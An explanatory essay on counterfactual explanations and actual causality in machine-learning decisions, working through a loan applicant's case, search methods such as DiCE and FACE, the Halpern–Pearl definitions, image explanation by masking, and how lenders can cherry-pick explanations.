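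A logical solver answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the lender would approve at least one input within a given distance of Anna's. Under the original formula, the answer is no for a distance of 1 and yes for 2. The program then tries 1.5 (yes) and 1.25 (no), and keeps halving the gap. According to Karimi and colleagues, one such method, MACE, gets within 0.00001 of the smallest possible distance in practice.

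An exact result also reveals the decision for every closer input. If Anna's closest counterfactual is 1.5 away, the lender would refuse anyone closer to her than that. Karimi and colleagues note that this is a privacy risk, because Anna could work out that the lender had refused a friend with similar details. Exact search can also be very slow. Finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard for neural networks and some combinations of decision trees, so no known method solves every case quickly.

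An auditor may only be able to submit inputs and see the decisions. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) designed LORE for this situation in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. LORE evolves copies of the applicant over ten generations by swapping values between copies and changing some at random, favouring copies that stay close to the applicant. It collects about a thousand of these neighbours and aims for half with the same decision as the applicant and half with the opposite one. It then trains a small decision tree on them and takes the counterfactuals from its branches. In one example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 would have got a loan with an income above 900, or with a different kind of job.

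These rules are true of the tree but may not be true of the model. On a German credit dataset, the tree agreed with the model about the applicant's own decision in 92.5% of cases. For Anna, a tree might put the dividing line at an income of 41, which would leave her with a score of 39. The auditor can find such errors by submitting the proposed input to the model.

*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) searches through real cases instead. The program links each person in the training data to similar people, and makes a link longer if it crosses a region with few people. In one version, it multiplies the length by −log p, where p is the estimated density halfway along the link. A link with a midpoint density of 0.01 then counts as more than six times as long as an equal link with a midpoint density of 0.5. The program finds the shortest route to a person with the desired decision,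 provided that the model is confident enough about that person and that enough similar people exist.

The result is always a real case, but the method needs the dataset and a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that one common implementation needs memory that grows with the square of the number of people, so the paper's experiments used only a sample of the data. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) builds on FACE and uses a statistical model of the data to judge how likely each part of a route is.

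Images are harder because most combinations of pixel values are noise. A generative model learns to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image, so a program can search over those numbers instead of the pixels. The result should look realistic if the generator is good, but it may not be the closest image that changes the output. Some researchers instead train a model to produce counterfactuals directly. Karimi and colleagues say this is fast but fails for some people and works poorly on data of mixed types.

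Changing one word of a text can be enough to change its classification. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of deleting "not" from "The movie is not that bad", which changes the label from positive to negative. A language model can generate more elaborate rewrites, but the classifier still has to label each one.

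### Why the same search produces adversarial examples

When researchers apply the 2017 search to an image classifier, the result often looks identical to the original image. Computer scientists had been producing such images since 2014 and called them adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model give the wrong answer. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such an example is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent.

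Part of the reason is the number of inputs. Anna has only three features to gain 12 points with. If a score were the sum of 10,000 pixel values, raising each by 0.0012 would also add 12 points, and the change to the image would be too small to see.

Researchers disagree about whether this is the whole explanation. Some think adversarial examples lie in regions where the model has seen little or no data. Others think the model uses patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't notice. If so, the tiny change shows what the model relied on, even though no person would count it as a reason.

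Wachter and colleagues distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by plausibility and choice of distance. They say that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and that the usual methods for generating them make small changes to many pixels instead of large changes to a few. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a classifier, and some adversarial images still fool one after being printed and photographed, so they can occur in the real world.

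Browne and Swift focus on whether the inputs mean anything to the person receiving the explanation, as income does and the redness of one pixel doesn't. They suggest that an explanation of an image could refer to the network's internal units if researchers knew what those units represented. Such an explanation might be that the network would have labelled a building as a car if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. In 2020, researchers could interpret only some units.

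*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) takes a third position, that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations have different purposes. An attacker wants a change that nobody notices, while someone explaining a decision wants a short list of changes that people can understand.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that a definition shouldn't depend on the user's intentions. He argues that the main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified. If a model were always right, one could still start from an image of a 3 and find the closest image that the model labels as a 9, but that image would really show a 9, so the model would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. He adds that a counterfactual has to be the closest alternative,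 whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

He also objects to Browne and Swift's view, arguing that attacks work on meaningful features too. For example, a loan applicant might get approved by falsely claiming to have two more pets.

With ten years in the job, Anna would get a loan that, under the repayment rule supposed earlier, she would not repay, so the model misclassifies that input. If a distance of 2 counts as close enough, the input is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's test, even though "ten years in the job" is an understandable reason for the model's decision. Freiesleben accepts that the same input can sometimes be both an adversarial example and a counterfactual explanation.

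His test also requires a correct answer to compare with the model's. Browne and Swift argue that a loan decision has no independent correct answer, because the decision determines what happens. Repayment might provide one, but the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Misclassification is therefore a useful test for an engineer looking for errors in an image classifier, but for Anna it matters more whether she can understand the features.

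### What plausibility costs

Many methods avoid strange results by requiring the counterfactual to be plausible, meaning that it resembles real cases. Karimi and colleagues describe three versions of this requirement: each value must lie within its permitted range, the whole input must lie in a region where data are common, or the input must be a real or typical case.

Each restriction rules out some inputs, so the closest remaining counterfactual is at least as far away as before. For the third law student, the counterfactual with a meaningless value for race was 1.74 away by unweighted squared L2. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 raised the distance to 5.81, and the GPA was still impossible. Wachter and colleagues found a realistic counterfactual by normalising the distance, but it was 30.17 away on the original scale.

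A stricter requirement can also change which features appear in the explanation. For example, the lender might have to cite a real applicant whom it approved, and choose the one closest to Anna by weighted L1 distance.

| Approved applicants on record | Closest to Anna | Distance | What the lender cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, Carla, Dev and Ella | Ben | 1.5 | Income 42 |
| Carla, Dev and Ella | Carla | 2 | Ten years in the job |
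| Dev and Ella | Dev | 2.38 | Income 35 and debt 3 |
| Ella | Ella | 4.5 | Income 50 and debt 18 |

Every row uses the same formula, and only the list of past applicants changes. In the last row, the lender would tell Anna that she would have got the loan with a higher income and more debt, even though more debt lowers her score. Anna would learn more from this explanation about who has applied before than about how the lender decides.

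Poyiadzi and colleagues defend the requirement partly because models tend to be less reliable where data are scarce. Someone who changed their circumstances to match an unusual counterfactual might get the loan and then default. That is a good reason to be careful with advice, but the counterfactual can still describe the model accurately. Implausible inputs can also reveal faults. The digit classifier that Ignatiev and colleagues studied relied on stray grey pixels that real images rarely have, and a search limited to realistic images might have missed this.

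### Checking the result

The most basic check is to test validity by running the model on the exact values the person will see, after any rounding. Someone comparing methods should also measure coverage, which Karimi and colleagues define by how many people get a plausible counterfactual when one exists. Otherwise, a method can look good simply by returning nothing in difficult cases.

Sparsity is the number of features that change. A simple test is to restore each changed feature to its original value and see whether the new decision remains. If the lender cites Ella's income of 50 and debt of 18, putting Anna's debt back to 10 raises the score from 40 to 48. The change in debt was unnecessary, and with debt at 10, an income of 42 would have been enough.

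To assess a counterfactual's plausibility, one can check that every value is possible and measure how far the counterfactual is from the nearest real case. Repeating the search without the plausibility requirement shows how much the requirement increased the counterfactual's distance from the original input.

Checking whether the search missed a closer counterfactual is harder. An exact solver can do this if the model is small enough. Otherwise, one can restart the search from other points, or test inputs between the original and the result to see whether the decision changes sooner. These tests can find a closer counterfactual but can't prove that none exists. Without an exact search, the lender should therefore tell Anna only that a change is enough to reverse the decision, not that it is the smallest such change.

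Bodria and colleagues also recommend measuring stability, which is whether similar people get similar explanations. They divide the difference between two explanations by the difference between the two inputs, and take the largest value among a person's neighbours. A high value may come from the model or from randomness in the search. Running the search again with the same model and input helps to tell these apart, because any difference between the two results must come from the search.

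## Assigning causes and degrees of responsibility to features

Suppose another lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment or earns less than £20,000. Farah has missed a payment and earns £15,000. If she had never missed a payment, the lender would still have refused her because of her income, and if she had earned £20,000, it would still have refused her because of the missed payment.

Every valid counterfactual for Farah therefore changes both features. She may also want to know whether the missed payment was a cause of the refusal. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither of Farah's problems passes, so by this test no single entry on her form caused the refusal. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

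### The Halpern–Pearl definition

A more permissive test comes from Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, who first published it in 2001. They imagine changing some of the other facts and then apply the but-for test. In a given structural causal model, a feature's value is an "actual cause" of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: The value and the outcome are both actual. Farah did miss a payment, and the lender did refuse her.
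- AC2: One can pick a set W of other variables and give them values, called a contingency, such that (a) changing the feature would then change the outcome, and (b) leaving the feature alone would not, even if any of the variables outside W went back to their actual values.
- AC3: The cause contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise, missing a payment and sneezing would together count as a cause.

To test whether the missed payment is a cause, we put Farah's income in W and set it to £20,000. The lender would then refuse her with the missed payment and approve her without it, so the missed payment is a cause. Her low income is also a cause, by the same reasoning.

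Condition (b) matters when one potential cause takes effect before another can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Condition (a) alone would make both throws causes, since each is decisive if the other child doesn't throw. To tell the throws apart, the model needs variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Suppose that Billy throws and Suzy doesn't. Condition (b) lets us restore the fact that his rock actually hit nothing. The bottle then stays whole, so his throw is not a cause. Suzy's throw meets condition (b) because her rock did hit the bottle.

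Halpern and Pearl tightened condition (b) in 2005 to handle a counterexample. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The original definition makes A's loading a cause because the prisoner's death would have depended on it if B had shot and C hadn't. The updated definition requires that, given A's loading, the prisoner would still die whichever of these two changes were made, together or alone. If the only change were that C didn't shoot, the prisoner would live, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

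Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, went further and required the variables in W to be held at their actual values. This makes condition (b) unnecessary. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because it is decisive if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit.

In Farah's case, by contrast, holding actual facts fixed never makes the missed payment decisive. Under the modified definition, the missed payment and the low income are together the cause, and each is only "part of a cause". If the lender had refused only people with both problems, each would have been a cause by itself. Under the earlier definitions, each problem is a cause whichever rule the lender uses, so those definitions don't distinguish the two situations.

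The earlier definitions also count some events as causes that most people would not. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. The antidote counts as a cause of the survival, because it would have been decisive if an assassin had added poison. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had tried to repair the theory with assumptions about what is normal, which can exclude far-fetched contingencies. Under the modified definition, the antidote is only part of a cause, along with the assassin's failure to poison the coffee.

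All three definitions count any factor that passes the but-for test as a cause. Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones. The modified definition can therefore differ from the earlier ones only by excluding a factor they count as a cause or by treating it as only part of a cause.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how much a cause matters by its degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the cause becomes decisive. A factor that is not a cause has degree 0. Farah's missed payment becomes decisive once her income changes, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2. Her income also has degree 1/2.

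The measure grew out of work on elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each winning vote is decisive and has degree 1. If it is 1001–0, each vote has degree 1/501. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively.

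The degrees of responsibility for an outcome can add up to more than 1. In the 6–5 election, the degrees of the six winning voters add up to 6. Chockler and Halpern also leave out intentions and alternative actions, which they think any judgement of moral responsibility must consider.

### What caused Anna's refusal

An analyst can apply the theory to Anna using a causal model that covers only the lender's formula. Her three inputs are then endogenous variables that the analyst can set separately, even if they are connected in her life.

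| Anna's input | Other change needed first | Degree on the earlier definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 30 | None | 1 | A cause |
| Four years in the job | None | 1 | A cause |
| Debt 10 | Income 32 | 1/2 | Not part of any cause |

Income and years pass the but-for test, but debt fails it. With an income of 32, however, she would have scored 30 with her debt and 40 without it. Changing one other feature, income, makes the debt decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2.

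The modified definition doesn't allow an income of 32, because Anna's income was 30. Unlike Farah's missed payment, Anna's debt also can't be part of a larger cause. AC3 rules this out, as the minimality requirement in Miller's definition did.

Halpern discusses a case with this structure in which company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river and company B dumps 60. If 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, only A is a cause under the modified definition. Under the earlier definitions, B is also a cause, provided that A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. Halpern observes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause, but he isn't sure what the right answer is. He knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and thinks the most one can show is that a definition is useful.

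That seems right for Anna. Whether her debt was "a cause" of the refusal depends on which contingencies count, which the formula doesn't specify. The modified definition gives the better answer if she wants to know which of her inputs could have changed the decision as things stood. The earlier definitions are better for finding out what counted against her, because the debt lowered her score by ten points and it would be odd to tell her that it played no part. Income and years qualify equally as causes under all the definitions, so none of them justifies calling one feature "the" cause.

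The degree of 1/2 depends on how many other variables must change, not on the size of the changes, so it doesn't measure how much the debt mattered. Someone with an income of 21, a debt of 1 and four years in the job also scores 28. Her debt also has a degree of 1/2, because it becomes decisive at an income of 32, but it lowers her score by only one point.

Causes and their degrees of responsibility also depend on the foil. Halpern and Pearl suggest a contrastive version of their definition, in which condition (a) requires the change to bring about a stated alternative, not just prevent the outcome. Under the lender's four-outcome scheme, Anna would have got the smaller loan if her debt had been 4 and nothing else had changed. Her debt is therefore a cause, with degree 1, of her getting a refusal rather than a smaller loan, and the three definitions agree on this.

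The debt can also receive some blame when someone is uncertain about Anna's situation. Chockler and Halpern define a "degree of blame" as the expected degree of responsibility, given that person's uncertainty. If one of ten marksmen has a live bullet and nobody knows which, each has a degree of blame of 1/10 for the death. Suppose an adviser knows Anna's debt and years but thinks her income is equally likely to be 30 or 36. At 36 she would score 34 with the debt and 44 without it, so the debt would be decisive. The debt's degree of blame is then (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4 on the earlier definitions and (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 on the modified one. Halpern proposes handling the smaller polluter the same way.

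### Who chooses the variables

All these verdicts depend on the causal model someone has built. For example, whether oxygen is a cause in a model of a forest fire depends on whether the modeller includes it as a variable or leaves it in the background. Halpern and Pearl call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it moves the argument to which model represents the world better.

Suppose Farah's lender uses a program that looks for missed payments first and checks income only if there are none. It refuses exactly the same people as before. But if the causal model includes a variable for whether the income check triggered a refusal, the missed payment becomes a cause under all three definitions, and the low income is not even part of a cause. The income check is in the same position as Billy, because the missed payment had already determined the outcome. Halpern gives an example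 about a fire with the same equations.

Nobody could discover this by submitting applications and looking at the decisions. An auditor without access to the code would give each factor a degree of 1/2, while one who had read it could give the missed payment 1 and the income 0. Even the 1 is debatable, because it depends on removing the missed payment while assuming the income check still doesn't trigger, when with an income of £15,000 it would. Chockler and Halpern note the same oddity in Suzy's case, and her degree falls back to 1/2 if one rules out such impossible combinations.

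Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which values the variables may take. If one candidate beats another 17–2, the two losing voters are not causes of the result. If there is also a third candidate for whom nobody votes, the two losing voters become causes under the earlier definitions. Likewise, if the lender's form had allowed only incomes of 30 or 45 and only four or ten years in the job, no contingency would have made Anna's debt decisive, and her debt would not have been a cause under any of the definitions.

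*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) applies the degree of responsibility to classifiers, which it can treat as black boxes. It also describes applications that declare some variables exogenous, which fixes their values and excludes them as candidate causes. If Anna's lender declared her years in the job exogenous, it could report that her income had degree 1 and her debt 1/2 without mentioning that it rewards long service. Halpern and Pearl's defence works when both sides can see the model and dispute it, but here the lender would choose the variables and Anna would see only the results.

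### Explaining images by hiding parts of them

These degrees are easy to work out by hand for three features, but in general a program may have to try a huge number of contingencies. Deciding whether a single value is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition, and is thought to be harder under the original one unless every variable has only two values. Computing the degree is at least as hard as deciding whether it is zero. Images have far too many pixels for an exact answer, so researchers approximate the degrees.

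In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) treat each pixel as a variable that is either visible or masked, meaning replaced with a preset value. The output variable records whether the network still gives the original label. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the network to give that label when all other pixels are masked.

Their measure of a pixel's importance, "sufficient responsibility", is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. This can differ from the degree of responsibility used in the voting examples. Farah's missed payment has a sufficient responsibility of 1, because it alone is enough for a refusal when her income is replaced with the masking value of £20,000. Its degree of responsibility is 1/2.

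The approximation is a program called ReX, which refines an idea already present in *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021). It works as follows:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles and run the network on every combination of visible and masked rectangles.
2. Score the rectangles. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives the rule: a part that is enough alone gets 1, and if the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each gets 1/5.
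3. Cut up the rectangles that matter and repeat, stopping when the pieces are smaller than ten pixels or all four score the same.
4. Start again from a new random cut, 20 times by default, and average the scores for each pixel.
5. Reveal pixels from the highest score down until the network returns the original label.

The number of calls to the network grows in proportion to 2ˢnN, where s is the number of parts in each cut, n the number of pixels and N the number of random starts. With s fixed at four, the number of calls grows linearly with the number of pixels. ReX took about six seconds per image on one graphics processor.

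Chockler and colleagues compared it with other tools on several sets of photographs. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, and Grad-CAM uses the network's internal layers. The table gives the average share of the image that each tool's explanations include on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| Network | ReX | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
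| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| ViT | 16.9% | 22.5% | 62.8% |
| ConvNext | 2.9% | 4.9% | 3.4% |

ReX looks for small explanations, so it has an advantage on this measure, although the researchers applied the same final step of revealing pixels to every tool's output. Results on other measures were more mixed. With ResNet50, 64% of ReX's explanation lay inside the human-drawn outline of the object on one dataset, twice Grad-CAM's share, but Grad-CAM and LIME did slightly better than ReX on another dataset.

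Overdetermination is common in photographs. One picture of a starfish contained four separate regions that were each enough for the label. Hiding any one of them would presumably have left the label unchanged, just as clearing Farah's record would have changed nothing. In a picture of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre alone was enough for the label.

A set of pixels can be sufficient for a label even when the model has little confidence in that label. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), the sufficient pixels got the right label with a confidence of only 0.04. A stricter "complete" explanation required 82% of the image.

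### What to put in place of the hidden pixels

ReX treats pixels as causally independent. Chockler and colleagues defend this by arguing that covering part of a photograph doesn't change the rest of it, however strongly neighbouring pixels are correlated. This is convincing as a claim about the network's input. A more serious difficulty is that a network can't ignore a pixel, so a covered pixel has to be replaced with some value, and ReX typically uses 0.

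The choice can determine the whole explanation, as Anna's case illustrates. Suppose the lender masks her inputs with reference values and looks for the smallest set of her actual values that is enough for a refusal.

| Masking values (income, debt, years) | Smallest set that is enough | Sufficient responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 0, 10 | Income and years | 1/2 each |
| 42, 10, 4 (Ben's) | Income | 1 |
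| 30, 10, 10 (Carla's) | Years | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | The empty set | 0 for every input |

If masked values are replaced with zeros, the lender refuses even the fully masked application, so none of Anna's values is needed to explain the refusal. A lender that reports such scores should therefore also state the masking values.

For images, *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) accepts that almost all the masked images ReX creates are unlike the data the network was trained on. *3D ReX* (2025), which extends the method to brain scans, says the choice of a meaningful mask is "open to debate" and depends on the data, the task and the model. It cites some researchers who found simple masks unsuitable for medical images, and others who found that masking with 0 produced explanations close to the outlines people had drawn around brain tumours. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals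 using Causal Explanations* (2026) still describes 0 as the typical masking value.

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, provide the most direct evidence that the choice of masking value matters. They computed explanations for a photograph of an ibex using several masking values. The network labelled every resulting set of pixels "ibex", but none of the sets included any part of the animal. No masking value was consistently best across three networks and three datasets, with 150 images from each dataset.

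They avoid needing a replacement value by switching off the parts of the network that process the hidden pixels. They tested this by pasting the explanations onto 100 plain-coloured backgrounds and checking how often the label stayed the same. Their explanations were generally more robust than those from masking. But when the backgrounds were photographs of other things, the label stayed the same on only about 20% of them at the strictest setting. The method also requires access to the network's internals, and the current version works only for convolutional networks, a type designed mainly for images.

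## Choosing among many valid counterfactuals

Every definition of a cause treats Anna's income and her years in the job alike, so the lender still has to decide which to tell her about. Counting only changes in whole thousands of pounds and whole years, there are 47 ways for her to gain exactly 12 points without making any of her inputs worse, and each gives the lender a true counterfactual.

There are many valid counterfactuals for three reasons. First, there are many ways to cross the decision boundary. Second, people use different distance functions, and the three that the lender tried on Anna's case each gave a different closest input. Third, people use the word "counterfactual" for different kinds of statement. "If your income had been £42,000" gives a value that Anna lacked. "If it had not been hot, we wouldn't have gone to the beach" cites a fact that was present, without saying what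 would have replaced it.

### Necessary and sufficient reasons

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) use nine axioms to classify these kinds. Each axiom is a property one might want in an explainer, a procedure that returns counterfactuals for a given case. Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the weather and the friend's favourite activity.

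| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

A necessary reason is a part of the actual case whose absence would have changed the decision. A global necessary reason applies to a whole class. For example, heat is a global necessary reason for the beach, because the classifier outputs the beach only when it is hot. A local necessary reason applies to one case, with everything else held fixed. If the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, both facts are local necessary reasons for the mountain, since replacing either with any other value changes the destination.

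A sufficient reason is a set of values whose presence would have changed the decision. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish three types, which one can see by asking why the classifier sends a friend who likes reading to the cinema on a freezing day:

- "Freezing and skiing" is a global sufficient reason against the cinema. Everyone with both values goes somewhere else, and the reason may include a value the case already has.
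- "Hot" is a sceptical sufficient reason. It contains only new values, and they guarantee another destination whatever the friend likes.
- "Skiing" is a credulous sufficient reason. It works on this freezing day, but the classifier sends skiers to the cinema when the weather is mild.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can satisfy certain combinations of axioms. One combination requires an explainer to answer every question (Success), never to return an empty explanation (Non-Triviality), and to cite only values that every case in the class shares (Coreness). The two mountain cases, "mild and climbing" and "freezing and skiing", have no value in common, so an explainer that satisfies Coreness has nothing to cite.

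Success, Novelty and Strong Validity are also impossible to satisfy together. Novelty allows only new values, and Strong Validity requires them to guarantee a different decision whatever the other features are. For example, a lender might refuse people with neither savings nor a steady job, give a small loan to people with exactly one of these, and give a large loan to people with both. An applicant with savings and no job gets the small loan. The only new values are having a job and having no savings. Neither guarantees a different decision, alone or combined with the other, because someone with a job and no savings also gets the small loan. An example in Amgoud and Cooper's appendix has this structure.

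An explainer that must always answer, using only new values, can therefore guarantee only that those values change the decision in this particular case. Explanations with this weaker guarantee are the credulous type, and Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing explainers produce them, including those that minimise a distance. They are the easiest type to check, since one run of the model is enough. Confirming a sceptical sufficient reason can require trying every combination of the other features.

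"An income of £42,000" is a credulous reason for Anna. Another applicant with that income, four years in the job and a debt of £20,000 would score only 30. "An income of £42,000 and a debt of £2,000" is a sceptical reason, because it gives a score of 40 even with no years in the job. It is much safer for Anna to rely on, since it would still hold if she changed employer. She has no necessary reasons of either kind, because she would still be refused if all her inputs changed slightly.

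Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. They infer this from earlier psychological research and did not test it. They also dismiss reasons that guarantee that some change to the listed features would alter the decision but don't specify which change. On their view, telling Anna that a different income could have altered the decision would not help her. That seems too harsh, since she can guess that her income would have to be higher.

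### Four rules for choosing

The usual rule is to report the smallest change that would alter the decision. This keeps as much of Anna's actual case as possible, and anyone with the same model and distance function can verify the result. But a change that is small by that distance function may still be a major change in Anna's life.

A lender could instead report the most feasible change, which is more useful to someone who plans to apply again. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare earning a raise through six months of gruelling work with waiting six months to qualify through longer employment. Most people would rather wait, but someone who needs credit now and can move straight to a better-paid job would want to hear about income. The burden of each change differs from person to person, and the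 lender rarely knows it. Barocas and colleagues also warn that an explanation limited to easy changes may hide that a decision depended largely on a fixed characteristic such as race.

Giving Anna several different counterfactuals reduces the need to guess, because she can compare them with what she knows about her own circumstances. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reports a moral argument for giving several, based on the capability approach, which judges how well off people are by the real options they have. On this argument, advice gives people real options only if they can act on it and it is varied enough to suit different preferences.

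Huang and Grote propose letting recipients choose a limited number of counterfactuals themselves and test them on the model. Anna could learn that the lender would still have refused her if she had cleared her debt, which no list of valid counterfactuals would tell her. But she might never ask about her years in the job if she didn't know that the model used them. Barocas and colleagues suggest giving people a varied set of counterfactuals as a starting point for their own tests.

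Both approaches reveal more of the model, which Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist. If Anna assumed that the lender's formula was a weighted sum, she could recover all of it from only three counterfactuals. She could compare "income 42" with "ten years in the job" and work out that six years count as much as £12,000 of income, or £2,000 a year. The third counterfactual, "income 35 and debt 3", requires £7,000 less income than the first but a £7,000 cut in debt, so a pound of debt counts as much as a pound of income.

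### Computing a diverse set

A program that returned the two closest inputs might tell Anna that an income of £42,000 would have been enough, and so would £43,000. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, addressed this problem with a method called DiCE. It searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together by minimising

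(1/k) Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms penalise a missed target and a large distance, as in the 2017 objective, and the third rewards diversity. K is the matrix of similarities between pairs of counterfactuals, Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and det(K) is its determinant. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − K₁₂², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. The idea for the diversity term comes from determinantal point processes, probability models that make similar items unlikely to appear together.

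The table applies this to Anna, using the weighted L1 distance from before. All the inputs are valid, so the first term is zero. The last column gives the total for λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, and the input with the lowest total is selected.

| Pair of counterfactuals | Average distance from Anna | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 42; income 43 | 1.56 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Income 42; ten years in the job | 1.75 | 0.95 | −0.08 |
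| Income 100; 40 years in the job | 10.38 | 1.00 | 4.19 |

The third pair is the most diverse, but Anna could not act on it. Without the distance term, the program would choose it over the second pair. Mothilal and colleagues therefore want a set to be feasible as well as diverse. Diversity also depends on the distance function, so a lender that returns several counterfactuals still has to decide how many pounds of income count as much as a year in the job.

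### Hidden assumptions and the lender's power

Barocas and colleagues argue that all such explanations rely on four assumptions that people easily overlook:

- **A change in a feature corresponds to an action.** Someone who waits for a raise gains income and service together, and so may need less income than the explanation states. A change of job has the opposite effect, as in Anna's case.
- **The data can put features on a common scale.** One lender's data might equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor's might equate it with $10,000. In Anna's case, the turning point is £2,000. If a year counts for more than that, income is the closer change, and if it counts for less, years are.
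- **The decision is separate from the rest of the person's life.** A person who is about to move to a job with better health insurance won't stay where they are to build up service for a loan.
- **The model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes.** In a monotonic model, more of a feature always helps or always hurts. A lender's model might instead favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five. And if loans come at different interest rates, a borrower who wants a cheap loan learns little from hearing what would have got her an expensive one.

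The lender has to leave most of the model out of an explanation, and Barocas and colleagues point out that choosing what to include gives it a new power over the applicant. For example, it could explain how to get a loan at the interest rate that earns it the most. They recommend that decision-makers at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest considering a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in another person's best interests, like the one a lawyer owes a client.

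US credit law limits this discretion in a different way. A lender that rejects an applicant must disclose the principal reasons, in practice no more than four. One method in the official guidance compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Ben, Carla, Dev and Ella all scored 40. Anna is 9.25 points below their average for income and 3 below it for years in the job, but she scores slightly above their average for debt. The lender would name income first and length of employment second, so Anna would learn that her years in the job counted. But she would not learn how much more of either she needed, and the lender would not have to say whether each figure was too high or too low. Barocas and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether firms use these methods.

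### Disagreement between explainers

Different methods can give different explanations for the same decision, which researchers call the disagreement problem. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the widely varying explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms gave for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, study the problem across many algorithms and warn that someone could choose an explanation that hides a model's reliance on an unethical feature.

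Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define cherry-picking for an explainer that has a set of models and methods and a rule for ranking the explanations they produce. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first. Suppose a lender prefers explanations that change the fewest features. It has cherry-picked if it tells a woman that she needed a higher income and two more years of work when being male would have been enough.

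The definition requires the lender to fix its ranking rule in advance, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it did, because more than one rule is reasonable. In another of Hinns and colleagues' examples, a lender has five valid counterfactuals, and the one that changes the fewest features changes income and gender. If the lender looks at the list first and then declares that it ranks by Euclidean distance on rescaled features, a counterfactual that leaves gender unchanged comes first, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044.

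They also measured how well randomness could hide the removal of features from the search. They used a version of DiCE that copies values at random from other people in the data, starting with one feature and adding more until the decision changes. They ran it on a standard income dataset, once with every feature open to change and once without the sensitive ones, and repeated this with 50 random seeds for the model and 50 for the search. In 25 of the 100 comparisons, the restricted search changed fewer features on average across the same 500 people, even though it had fewer options. An auditor therefore couldn't conclude from the number of features changed that someone had removed sex and marital status from the search.

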